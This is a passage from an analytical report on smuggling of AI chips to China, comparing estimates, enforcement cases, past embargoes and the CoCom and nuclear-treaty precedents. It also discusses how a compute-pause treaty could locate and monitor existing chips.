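The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips is legal in China, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. In 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have chips. Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 dealers each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips that year. Values near the middle of both ranges, 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks about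 82% of smuggled chips go through dealers, since some buyers arrange their own imports, so the total for 2024 would be about 146,000.

Fewer reporters counted dealers in 2025, so Epoch AI widens its range for the number of dealers to between 20 and 200. It also allows for much larger dealers from April to July, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China to comply with the earlier rules. One dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in those months. For both years together, the resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

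Epoch AI averages the two simulations, with more weight on diversion, to get its estimate of 660,000. Averaging also narrows the range, so the combined lower end, 290,000, is higher than the lower end of either estimate alone. This narrowing is not fully justified, because the two methods can share errors. Both rely on much the same newspaper reporting, and five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence. About 200,000 is therefore a safer lower bound than 290,000.

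### How much depends on the detection rate

Nobody has measured how much chip smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI bases its 25% partly on other white-collar crimes, citing detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects chip smugglers to do worse than drug smugglers at staying hidden, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover that person's earlier shipments. This is reasonable, but it is still an analogy, and Epoch AI's 90% range for the rate runs from 10% to 80%. (A footnote puts the top at 60%.)

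Dividing the same 150,000 by different rates shows how much the choice matters:

| Share of smuggling detected | H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | about 190,000 |

The top and bottom rows are very close to the ends of Epoch AI's range for diversion, so nearly all of the spread comes from the detection rate and little from doubts about particular cases.

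The detection rate is also hard to estimate because large cases are rarely discovered, and each adds many chips to the count at once. Without Supermicro and Megaspeed, Epoch AI's list would contain ten cases totaling only about 30,000 H100-equivalents. Assuming a 25% detection rate, the estimated total would then have been around 120,000, even before allowing for false reports.

### What CNAS and ChinaTalk found

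Two other groups have published estimates. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a median of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a 90% range that Epoch AI gives as 20,000 to 800,000. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Aqib Zakaria extended the count through 2025. He took CNAS's median for 2024, treated each chip as one H100, and added a simulation of 2025.

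| Estimate, in H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 | not covered | not covered |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 312,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Much of the difference for 2025 comes from which chips each estimate assumes were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s. A B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. The two totals are closer when counted in chips, at 378,000 and 466,000.

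The agreement between these estimates is weaker support than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on CNAS's method. All three also depend on a few large cases. News of the Supermicro charges alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000.

In its own rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The quantities some sellers gave implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, since dealers can easily advertise chips they don't have.

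### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

Customs records provide a check that doesn't depend on journalists, prosecutors or an assumed detection rate. When a server goes from Malaysia to China, both countries should record it. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares the two sets of records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have good reason to hide shipments from Malaysian customs but much less reason to hide them from Chinese customs, which would explain why the missing $3.2 billion appears only in China's records.

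If all of that money bought banned AI servers, it would have paid for roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents. The lower figure assumes $25,000 per H100, as in several cases on Epoch AI's list, and the higher one assumes the price of the newer servers in the Supermicro case. Adding the Supermicro servers, which reportedly went to Thailand, brings the total to about 200,000 to 320,000. That total covers just two routes and is close to the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

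The gap does not prove smuggling, because trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. For example, China may list a server as Malaysian because it was assembled there, while Malaysia lists it as an export to Singapore, its first stop. Not every server contains AI chips, and some of the $3.2 billion may belong to cases already on Epoch AI's list, because Megaspeed had data centres in Malaysia. Still, few innocent explanations would account for a sixfold gap between the two countries' figures.

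Documented shipments add up to far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched trade data for 2023 to 2025 and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong or mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. They were worth $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS counted only chips named in a document, and says its total almost certainly understates the true volume.

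Seizures are also small. Malaysia introduced permits for moving American AI chips in 2025, under pressure from Washington. The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport* reports that customs officers found 72 servers worth about $13 million there in June 2026. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that they stopped another shipment in October, which had been falsely declared as electrical components. In 2024 and 2025, the trade gap grew by the combined value of these two shipments about every six days on average.

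### Supermicro

The largest criminal case concerns employees of Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged several of them, including a co-founder, with smuggling servers to China. Prosecutors say the employees sold about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia that passed them on to China.

The number of those servers that reached China is less certain. Prosecutors give a specific figure only for April and May 2025, when they say $510 million worth arrived there. That would be about 29,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of the total that Epoch AI lists for the case. But prosecutors also allege that the buyer could not store or use so many servers, and that most of them went to China through brokers.

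Thailand's limited data centre capacity makes that allegation more plausible. Press reports identify the buyer as OBON, a firm in Bangkok. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points out that $2.5 billion of these servers would need over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. A little-known company could hardly have run that many servers unnoticed.

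These are still charges, as are most entries on Epoch AI's list. One of the best-established cases is Hao Global, where a plea deal covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, less than 1% of the total.

### Megaspeed

The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker, although the company has attracted far more attention. Megaspeed bought Nvidia servers, put them in data centres in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese companies such as Alibaba, which was generally legal. From 2023 to November 2025 it reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion. In late 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. Epoch AI's list counts the 50,000 that Nvidia could not find.

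Nvidia has since said it visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but it has not said how many chips the warehouses held. According to Bloomberg reporting that Grunewald cites, Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies any smuggling. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a company statement that inspections by the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of violations.

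Investigators have not settled whether Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), and Singapore is looking into possible fraud. If Megaspeed smuggled nothing, the adjusted total would drop from 150,000 to about 110,000. At a 25% detection rate, this would lower the diversion estimate from 600,000 to about 440,000, which is a sizeable change but still well within the existing range.

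A newer allegation could raise the estimate. The Information reported in autumn 2026 that a senior Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China, citing two people who know her. The alleged total is larger than the 157,000 chips in all twelve of Epoch AI's cases combined. It is unclear how much of it overlaps with Megaspeed's own purchases. It also can't simply be added to Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000, which already allows for a great deal of smuggling that nobody had reported by April.

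Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion. By December 2026, after 11 hours of closed questioning in the House of Representatives, he had acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". But *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) says that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia is still investigating.

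Senators at the hearings asked repeatedly how many chips had gone to Megaspeed but did not get a number. McGuire calls the answers evasive in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December. Four years into the controls, neither Congress nor Nvidia has published a count of how many chips got past them.

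### What the enforcement agency can do

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls. In mid-2025 its annual budget for all export controls was $191 million, of which about $55 million went to enforcement. The Supermicro servers alone were allegedly worth 45 times that enforcement budget. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three of the cases that newspapers reported in 2024.

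BIS's enforcement budget had shrunk in real terms even though its work grew sharply in 2022, with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the new chip controls. The White House requested $313 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2026, a 64% increase. CNAS argues that the money would probably pay for itself, since several of the smuggling cases from 2024 could each have brought a fine of over $200 million.

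Megaspeed is an example of thin enforcement. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in late 2024, and the government later relied on the seller of the chips to audit the buyer. Nvidia reportedly stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Bloomberg found that the company still imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Other Nvidia customers had continued to supply it. The criminal investigation is still open two years after the first inquiry.

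Simple checks could have raised questions much sooner. Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, then bought billions of dollars' worth of chips, and Thailand's power capacity was a reason to question the Supermicro orders. Grunewald notes that in most of the known cases, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than it had any clear use for. This suggests that much of the leakage comes from weak enforcement and could be reduced. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, so that officials can ask such questions before the chips leave. It is too early to know how much difference this makes.

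### Do the controls leak badly, or do they mostly hold?

There is a good case that many chips get past today's export controls. Smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. ChinaTalk estimates that China has obtained about as much foreign compute illegally (452,000 H100-equivalents) as legally (460,000). At the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips would make up most of the compute in China.

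But the controls have also kept many chips out of China. Since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI compute has ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself, and 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) estimates that the roughly 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 would fill one or two leading AI supercomputers.

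The high prices buyers pay for smuggled chips are also evidence that banned chips are hard to get. Epoch AI says that smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charged. One broker's order, worth about $50 million at the maker's price, sold for $103 million.

The controls also reduced what China could buy legally. Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s before the 2025 ban and got about 220,000 H100-equivalents. At $25,000 each, the same money would have bought 720,000 H100s. The difference of 500,000 is not far below Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled. This comparison somewhat overstates the loss, because the H20's high memory bandwidth makes it better at running models than its speed suggests.

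On balance, the controls have kept China from getting most of the advanced chips it would otherwise have bought, which is a real success for a government trying to stay ahead of China. A pause would need much tighter control. In 100 days, 290,000 H100s could reach even the loosest proposed cap, and Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is more than twice that number. Those chips are scattered among many buyers, and ChinaTalk questions how well they would work in very large clusters without Nvidia's support. Neither problem would matter much at the strictest cap, where about 290 chips are enough. One Chinese dealer told the *New York Times* in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 from him at a time. A treaty might let fewer chips through than an embargo because it could put inspectors in the buyer's country, but at the strictest cap it would have to catch single orders of that size.

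## Would a treaty leak as much as an embargo?

Almost everything known about chip smuggling comes from an embargo, which one side imposes and the other side's government has little reason to enforce. Chinese law lets dealers sell smuggled AI chips openly. If China joined a pause agreement, it would have to ban that trade and enforce the ban, so today's smuggling figures may be a poor guide to how a treaty would work.

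There is no treaty on AI chips, but governments have tried to withhold other technology before. The sanctions on Russia are the best measured case. The Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc and the controls on nuclear equipment are also useful because in both cases goods leaked through countries that had agreed to the rules.

### What the sanctions on Russia achieved

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union, the United States, Britain, Japan and several allies stopped selling it goods that its weapons makers need. Their common list covers 50 types, from integrated circuits to bearings and computer-controlled machine tools. Direct sales from these countries have almost ended. A country at war needs more of these goods, but the value of Russia's imports of them from all countries still fell by more than half for an extended period, according to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*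 (Risinger and Hilgenstock, Kyiv School of Economics, 2026).

Russia no longer publishes detailed trade data, so this figure depends on what other countries report selling to it. In an earlier edition of the tracker, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) compared such reports with customs records of individual shipments and concluded that sellers leave out a meaningful amount. Sellers have had more reason to hide sales since 2022, so the real drop is probably smaller.

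In *Trade sanctions* (2025), Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues used Russian customs data and company accounts up to the end of 2023 and found that Russia's imports of banned goods from the sanctioning countries fell 55%. Imports of the same products from all countries fell only 27%, because other suppliers filled part of the gap. Output at Russian firms that had relied on the banned imports fell 14%.

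Other studies found that the sanctions had less effect. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) calculated in *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?* that by 2023 new suppliers had fully replaced the lost imports for 73% of the products on the common list. Bruegel's *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (2024) put Russia's imports of battlefield goods close to their pre-invasion level. Part of the disagreement comes from the method of counting. Emlinger and Lefebvre count product categories, so a minor category weighs as much as one worth a hundred times more. The rest is probably due to timing, because both studies describe the period before Western governments began to put serious pressure on transit countries.

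That pressure seems to have achieved more than the original bans. *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the bans raised the cost of trading with Russia by only 19%, far less than a fully enforced ban would have. After Western governments pressed intermediary countries in early 2024, exports fell to 8% of the pre-war level. There were few governments to persuade. *European weapons still reach Russia. More than a third pass through Turkey* (De La Feld, 2026) reports the same institute's finding that 36% of the European military goods reaching Russia went through Turkey, 23% through China, 16% through Hong Kong and 10% through the United Arab Emirates.

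A trade route can close quickly, as India's to Russia did in 2024. India's monthly sales to Russia of one group of electronic goods rose from at most $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. The US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks that July about handling such deals, and in September sales fell to $7 million. Risinger and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the threat of US sanctions on foreign banks, though Russia and India were also trying to balance their trade. Simulations in *The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia* also suggest that export bans on third countries are effective.

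Some smugglers don't need a transit country's help. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025) describes European exports that left for Armenia, Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan by way of Russia and never arrived. These made up about half of the extra exports to the three countries in 2022 and 2023. Together with goods resold from the three countries, they offset less than 10% of the sanctions' overall impact, but more than 50% for many products. A pause depends on one product, AI chips, and a low average across all goods wouldn't mean that few chips got through.

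### Substitutes and prices

Russia's results differ a great deal from one type of good to another, and the main reason is whether China makes a replacement.

Computer-controlled machine tools are the only group on the list that Russia now imports more of than before the war. It used to buy them from Western countries and now buys them from China. But China could not replace the integrated circuits for precision weapons that Russia bought mostly from the Netherlands. Dutch sales of these circuits were about $20 million a month in 2021 and reached $63 million that December, apparently because Russia was building a stockpile. Hong Kong became the largest supplier, but its sales hardly match what the Dutch alone used to send, and some of them are probably Western chips resold at a higher price.

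AI chips are much more like the circuits than the machine tools, because few firms can make them and Chinese production is still far behind. The embargo on Russia has therefore worked best on the goods most like AI chips, which a pause agreement would withhold.

Russia also pays more. Prices of controlled Chinese goods sold to Russia rose 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). In *From sanctions to price surges*, the Bank of Finland research on these prices, Korhonen and Simola (2025) take the increases as strong evidence that sanctions limited Russia's access. For example, the value of China's ball bearing sales to Russia rose 76% while the quantity fell 13%, so the price about doubled, according to Ma's *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying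 a nearly 90% markup* (2025).

By 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what China's other customers paid. Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that Russia's premium over world prices, across all suppliers, was below 50% for most of the war.

Even the largest of these mark-ups would not deter a state from breaking a strict compute cap. At four times the normal price, enough H100s to reach the strictest cap in 100 days would cost $36 million. For the loosest cap, the chips would cost $36 billion. Few governments could spend that much, and even fewer could do so secretly.

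Sanctions on Russia reduced volumes and raised costs, but they did not stop it from making weapons. De La Feld cites an investigation that found Western components widely used in Geran-2 drones. Russia reportedly launched more than 4,600 of these drones in the first seven weeks of 2026. A drone factory can cope with fewer parts by making fewer drones, whereas someone training one forbidden model needs to succeed only once.

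### Toshiba, Kongsberg and CoCom

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was an informal body through which the United States, its European allies and Japan agreed on what not to sell to communist countries. Each government applied the rules to its own companies.

In April 1981 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine contracted to sell the Soviet Union four milling machines for $17.4 million. The machines moved along nine axes and could cut very smooth propellers, which make submarines quieter and harder to track. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controls. CoCom prohibited the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes, but both companies obtained licences by telling their governments that the equipment was less capable than it was, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case*.

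Neither government seems to have checked. According to the US National Academies, Japan's regulators largely trusted firms to fill in their applications truthfully. The case became public only in 1987. The US State Department's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) says that Japan and Norway had lacked adequate penalties and strengthened their laws afterwards.

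It is unclear how much the Soviet navy gained. By one account, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and then traced the cause. But the people describing the damage had their own interests. In the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*, an official recalls that many in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's information to argue for more spending on submarines.

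CoCom also leaked through countries outside it. According to The Insider, an estimated hundred Austrian firms ordered components for Yugoslavia but sent them to East Germany, Poland or the Soviet Union. Austria tightened its controls under American pressure, but loopholes remained. CoCom's overall effect is much harder to measure than the effect of the Russia sanctions. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* argues that export controls were critical to the West's victory, while The Insider says the technological gap narrowed significantly in the decade before the Toshiba case.

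The weak point in the Toshiba case was a licensing office that believed what the seller wrote. Huawei's shell company exploited the same weakness at TSMC four decades later. A treaty would have this problem too if it let each member license its own companies without checking their claims, even if the governments had signed sincerely. Inspecting the machine or chip itself is a better safeguard.

### The A. Q. Khan network

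Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that uses centrifuges to enrich uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to a few per cent for most power reactors and about 90% for weapons. Khan returned to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of who supplied the parts. Pakistan then bought many of the components from European firms and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

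Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya ordered parts for about 10,000 centrifuges, and a factory in Malaysia made some of the parts. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a ship, the BBC China, to an Italian port and found centrifuge parts on board. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December.

Libya and Iran had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. At the time, inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared, and neither government declared its centrifuges. Intelligence services took years to get inside the network and expose Libya's purchases.

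The controls probably slowed Iran and Libya. Iran acquired its first centrifuge designs in 1987 but did not announce that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade until 2006, and Libya never got a plant working. Technical trouble at home explains part of this, so nobody can say how many of Iran's 19 years were due to the controls.

### Is a chip harder to guard than uranium?

Proposals for an AI treaty often borrow from nuclear agreements, but enriched uranium and AI chips are very different things to guard.

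| | Weapons-grade uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters | about 25 kg of uranium-235 for one bomb, by the nuclear inspectors' rule of thumb | 290 to 290,000 H100s, depending on the cap |
| Ordinary civilian demand | very small | millions of chips a year |
| Signs of misuse | enrichment level, radiation, stray particles | none on the chip itself |
| Equipment needed to make it | centrifuges, which several states have copied | a chip factory, with EUV machines for the best chips |
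| Useful life | practically unlimited | a few years |

Uranium is easier to guard than AI chips in two respects. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to own weapons-grade uranium, whereas thousands of companies have good reasons to own AI chips. Inspectors can also measure how enriched a uranium sample is, which is good evidence of its intended use, but a chip looks the same whether it has been answering customers' questions or training a banned model.

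Harack, Trager and colleagues treat this as the central difficulty in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that AI agreements resembling older ones, such as those on civilian nuclear energy, would be about as easy to verify. Rules about what data centres may compute are a new problem, and they think compliance can't be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort.

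Chip production is easier to control than centrifuge production. With drawings and the right suppliers, a state can have centrifuge parts made in ordinary precision workshops, as happened at the factory in Malaysia. An EUV machine can't be made that way, and China is still struggling to copy one even with the help of former ASML engineers. Secret production of new chips would therefore be easier to prevent under a pause agreement than secret centrifuge production is under the nuclear treaty, but existing chips would be harder to guard.

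### Companies and private groups

A treaty improves most on an embargo when the violator is a company or private group acting without its government's help. Today foreign researchers can use the gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records only as a clue. A Chinese government that wanted to stop the trade could look up the importers and close the dealers who now advertise online.

Demand for smuggled chips would fall as well. Most buyers presumably want them for ordinary business and pay extra because legal chips are scarce. If the agreement let members buy and sell chips for use in monitored data centres, as Scher and colleagues propose, these buyers would have little reason to deal with smugglers. The remaining customers, who would want chips for something forbidden, would be fewer but more determined.

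Beijing's signature would not guarantee enforcement everywhere in China. During the clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. This changed when the central government sent its own inspection teams. Officials proud of their city's AI company might well protect it in the same way.

Suppose Chinese enforcement cut smuggling by 90% from Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, 480,000 H100-equivalents. If one year's remaining 48,000 were all in one place, they would need about 20 months to reach the loosest proposed cap, 10^27 FLOP, which would give the authorities a fair chance of finding them. At the strictest cap, the same chips would be enough for about 165 separate violations, each taking 100 days. Halting production would reduce smuggling further, because smugglers could divert only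 existing chips.

### States that stay out

For a state that refuses to join, the treaty is an embargo, so the evidence from Russia applies fairly directly. But this embargo would have fewer gaps if both the United States and China took part. About three-quarters of Russia's imports of listed goods now come from China, which never joined the sanctions. If China joined an embargo on AI chips, no large producer would be outside it.

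The holdout would have to smuggle chips and rent them abroad. Like Russia with integrated circuits, it could expect smaller volumes at higher prices through a handful of transit countries. Those countries would face pressure from both Washington and Beijing, whereas India's sales collapsed within two months under pressure from Washington alone.

This should keep most holdouts from gathering 290,000 chips, but it would not reliably stop them from gathering 290. That many chips fit into about 36 ordinary eight-chip servers, half as many servers as Malaysian customs found in a single airport seizure.

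### Members that cheat

A treaty may do no better than an embargo in the hardest case, which is a government that signs the agreement and breaks it in secret. It has money, intelligence services and control over its own customs records. The Soviet Union ran one state programme that used the KGB and military intelligence to acquire Western technology for its weapons, and another to divert manufacturing equipment for its industries. Libya and Iran spent years buying centrifuge technology while they were members in good standing of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was supposed to prevent this.

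The largest powers could cheat without smuggling in any chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and one-seventh of those could reach the loosest cap in 100 days. The United States had roughly 16 million on the same estimates, so it would need to hide less than 2% of its chips. Border controls, licences and pressure on transit countries have no effect on chips already inside the country, so stopping a cheating member would depend on whether inspectors can find those chips and keep track of them.

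## Could chips that already exist be found and watched?

At the end of 2025, the world had AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. A halt to new production would leave all of them in place.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the job of controlling chips into three tasks:

- Stop new chips from escaping, so that each one goes from the factory to a monitored site.
- Find the existing chips that their owners have not declared.
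- Watch the declared chips, so that nobody uses them for forbidden training.

They expect the first task to succeed because few firms make AI chips, so members could track or halt all production. Hidden stocks could then no longer grow. Members would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, and any they missed would wear out within a few years.

A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these controls. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore judge a monitoring system by its weakest part. Suppose inspectors had a 95% chance of catching forbidden training at a declared site but a 30% chance of finding an undeclared one. The cheating government would use an undeclared site, and its risk of discovery would be 30% however many inspectors watched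 the declared ones.

### Who owns the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips can be traced to a named company. They took these figures from Epoch AI and describe them as chip counts, but the figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total.

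According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Honest declarations from these five American companies would cover most of the world's stock of chips.

The other 4.5 million are harder to trace. Chinese buyers own about 1.1 million, and everyone else owns 3.4 million. Epoch AI lists smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, firms that run their own models and national laboratories among these other owners, and few of them have a reason to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of these chips too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is loose, because a million H100s could reach even the highest proposed cap, 10^27 FLOP, in about a month. But they would draw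 about a gigawatt, and a single site using that much power would be very hard to miss.

The records are weakest for China. Epoch AI lists the largest American owners individually but groups all Chinese buyers together, so American inspectors would start with much less information than Chinese ones. The Chinese figure also leaves out the estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. Many of these are probably counted among the 3.4 million attributed to other owners, who bought them before they were smuggled. If so, a good part of the missing million may be in China.

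None of these counts include consumer graphics cards. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful ones are nearly as capable as AI chips, so a strict agreement might have to cover them or limit what they can do.

Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Koopmanschap and Barten say that Epoch AI has used public sources to locate sites holding 15% of the stock. It finds these sites through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, then uses satellite images and building permits to estimate how many chips each one holds.

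The 15% seems to come from an earlier count. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. The same sites would hold only 12% of 20.2 million, though Epoch AI has kept updating its database since. The remaining chips may still be possible to find, because Epoch AI looked only for very large sites and couldn't require anyone to disclose an address. Under an agreement, owners would have to declare their sites, and outside evidence would serve mainly to check those declarations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several such checks.

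### How small a site can satellites find?

Data centres can be recognised from above mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat, so it needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, even though the chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. A building that small with that much cooling is unusual, since in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

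Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that detects data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its test data and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are weak evidence for a cut-off at 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the cut-off rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They give no false-alarm rate, which would determine how many wrongly flagged buildings inspectors had to visit.

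However, there are good physical reasons to expect a cut-off near that size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling looks like ordinary air conditioning.

Electricity records have the same limitation. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts. An international agency could plausibly visit a thousand sites but not 30,000. With a 0.1-megawatt threshold, it would also have to rule out the many ordinary businesses that use as much power.

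The table shows how long a site of each size would take to reach three of the proposed caps, assuming the same speed and 40% utilisation as the earlier examples.

| H100s at the site | Power | Visible to satellites, if nobody hides it | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | yes | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | mostly | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
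| 1,000 | 1 MW | probably not | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | no | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |

Satellites can do a good deal to enforce the loosest cap, because a single site small enough to avoid detection would need at least eight years to reach it. They can do little to enforce the strictest cap, which a site with only 1,000 chips could reach in a month.

Deliberate concealment makes every row worse. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult. A site with 100,000 H100s could reach even the loosest cap in less than ten months. They say concealment has been little studied, so this range is very uncertain.

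Several small sites may also be able to share one training run, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects members of an agreement to know about the large clusters, and identifies small, secret ones as the gap.

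### Keeping track of chips after the first count

Inspectors would track chips by recording each one when it left the factory or when its owner declared it, then checking that it stayed where it was supposed to be. Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compare ways of checking a chip's location that the United States could introduce within about a year. They rate visits by inspectors as highly effective but expensive. Video inspections are cheaper but easier to fake. Inspectors could also ask a buyer at short notice to send back a few randomly chosen chips, which the buyer could not do if it had resold them.

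A chip can also help to prove its location. Trusted servers in known places send it a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and not invasive, though it reveals little about chips that are still in a warehouse or on a ship. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

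Visits can fail too. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment runs and confirm the identity of the people who show them around. Inspectors who lived near the site and came every day would be harder to fool with replicas, because working servers have users, give off heat and carry network traffic.

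### Watching power and network traffic

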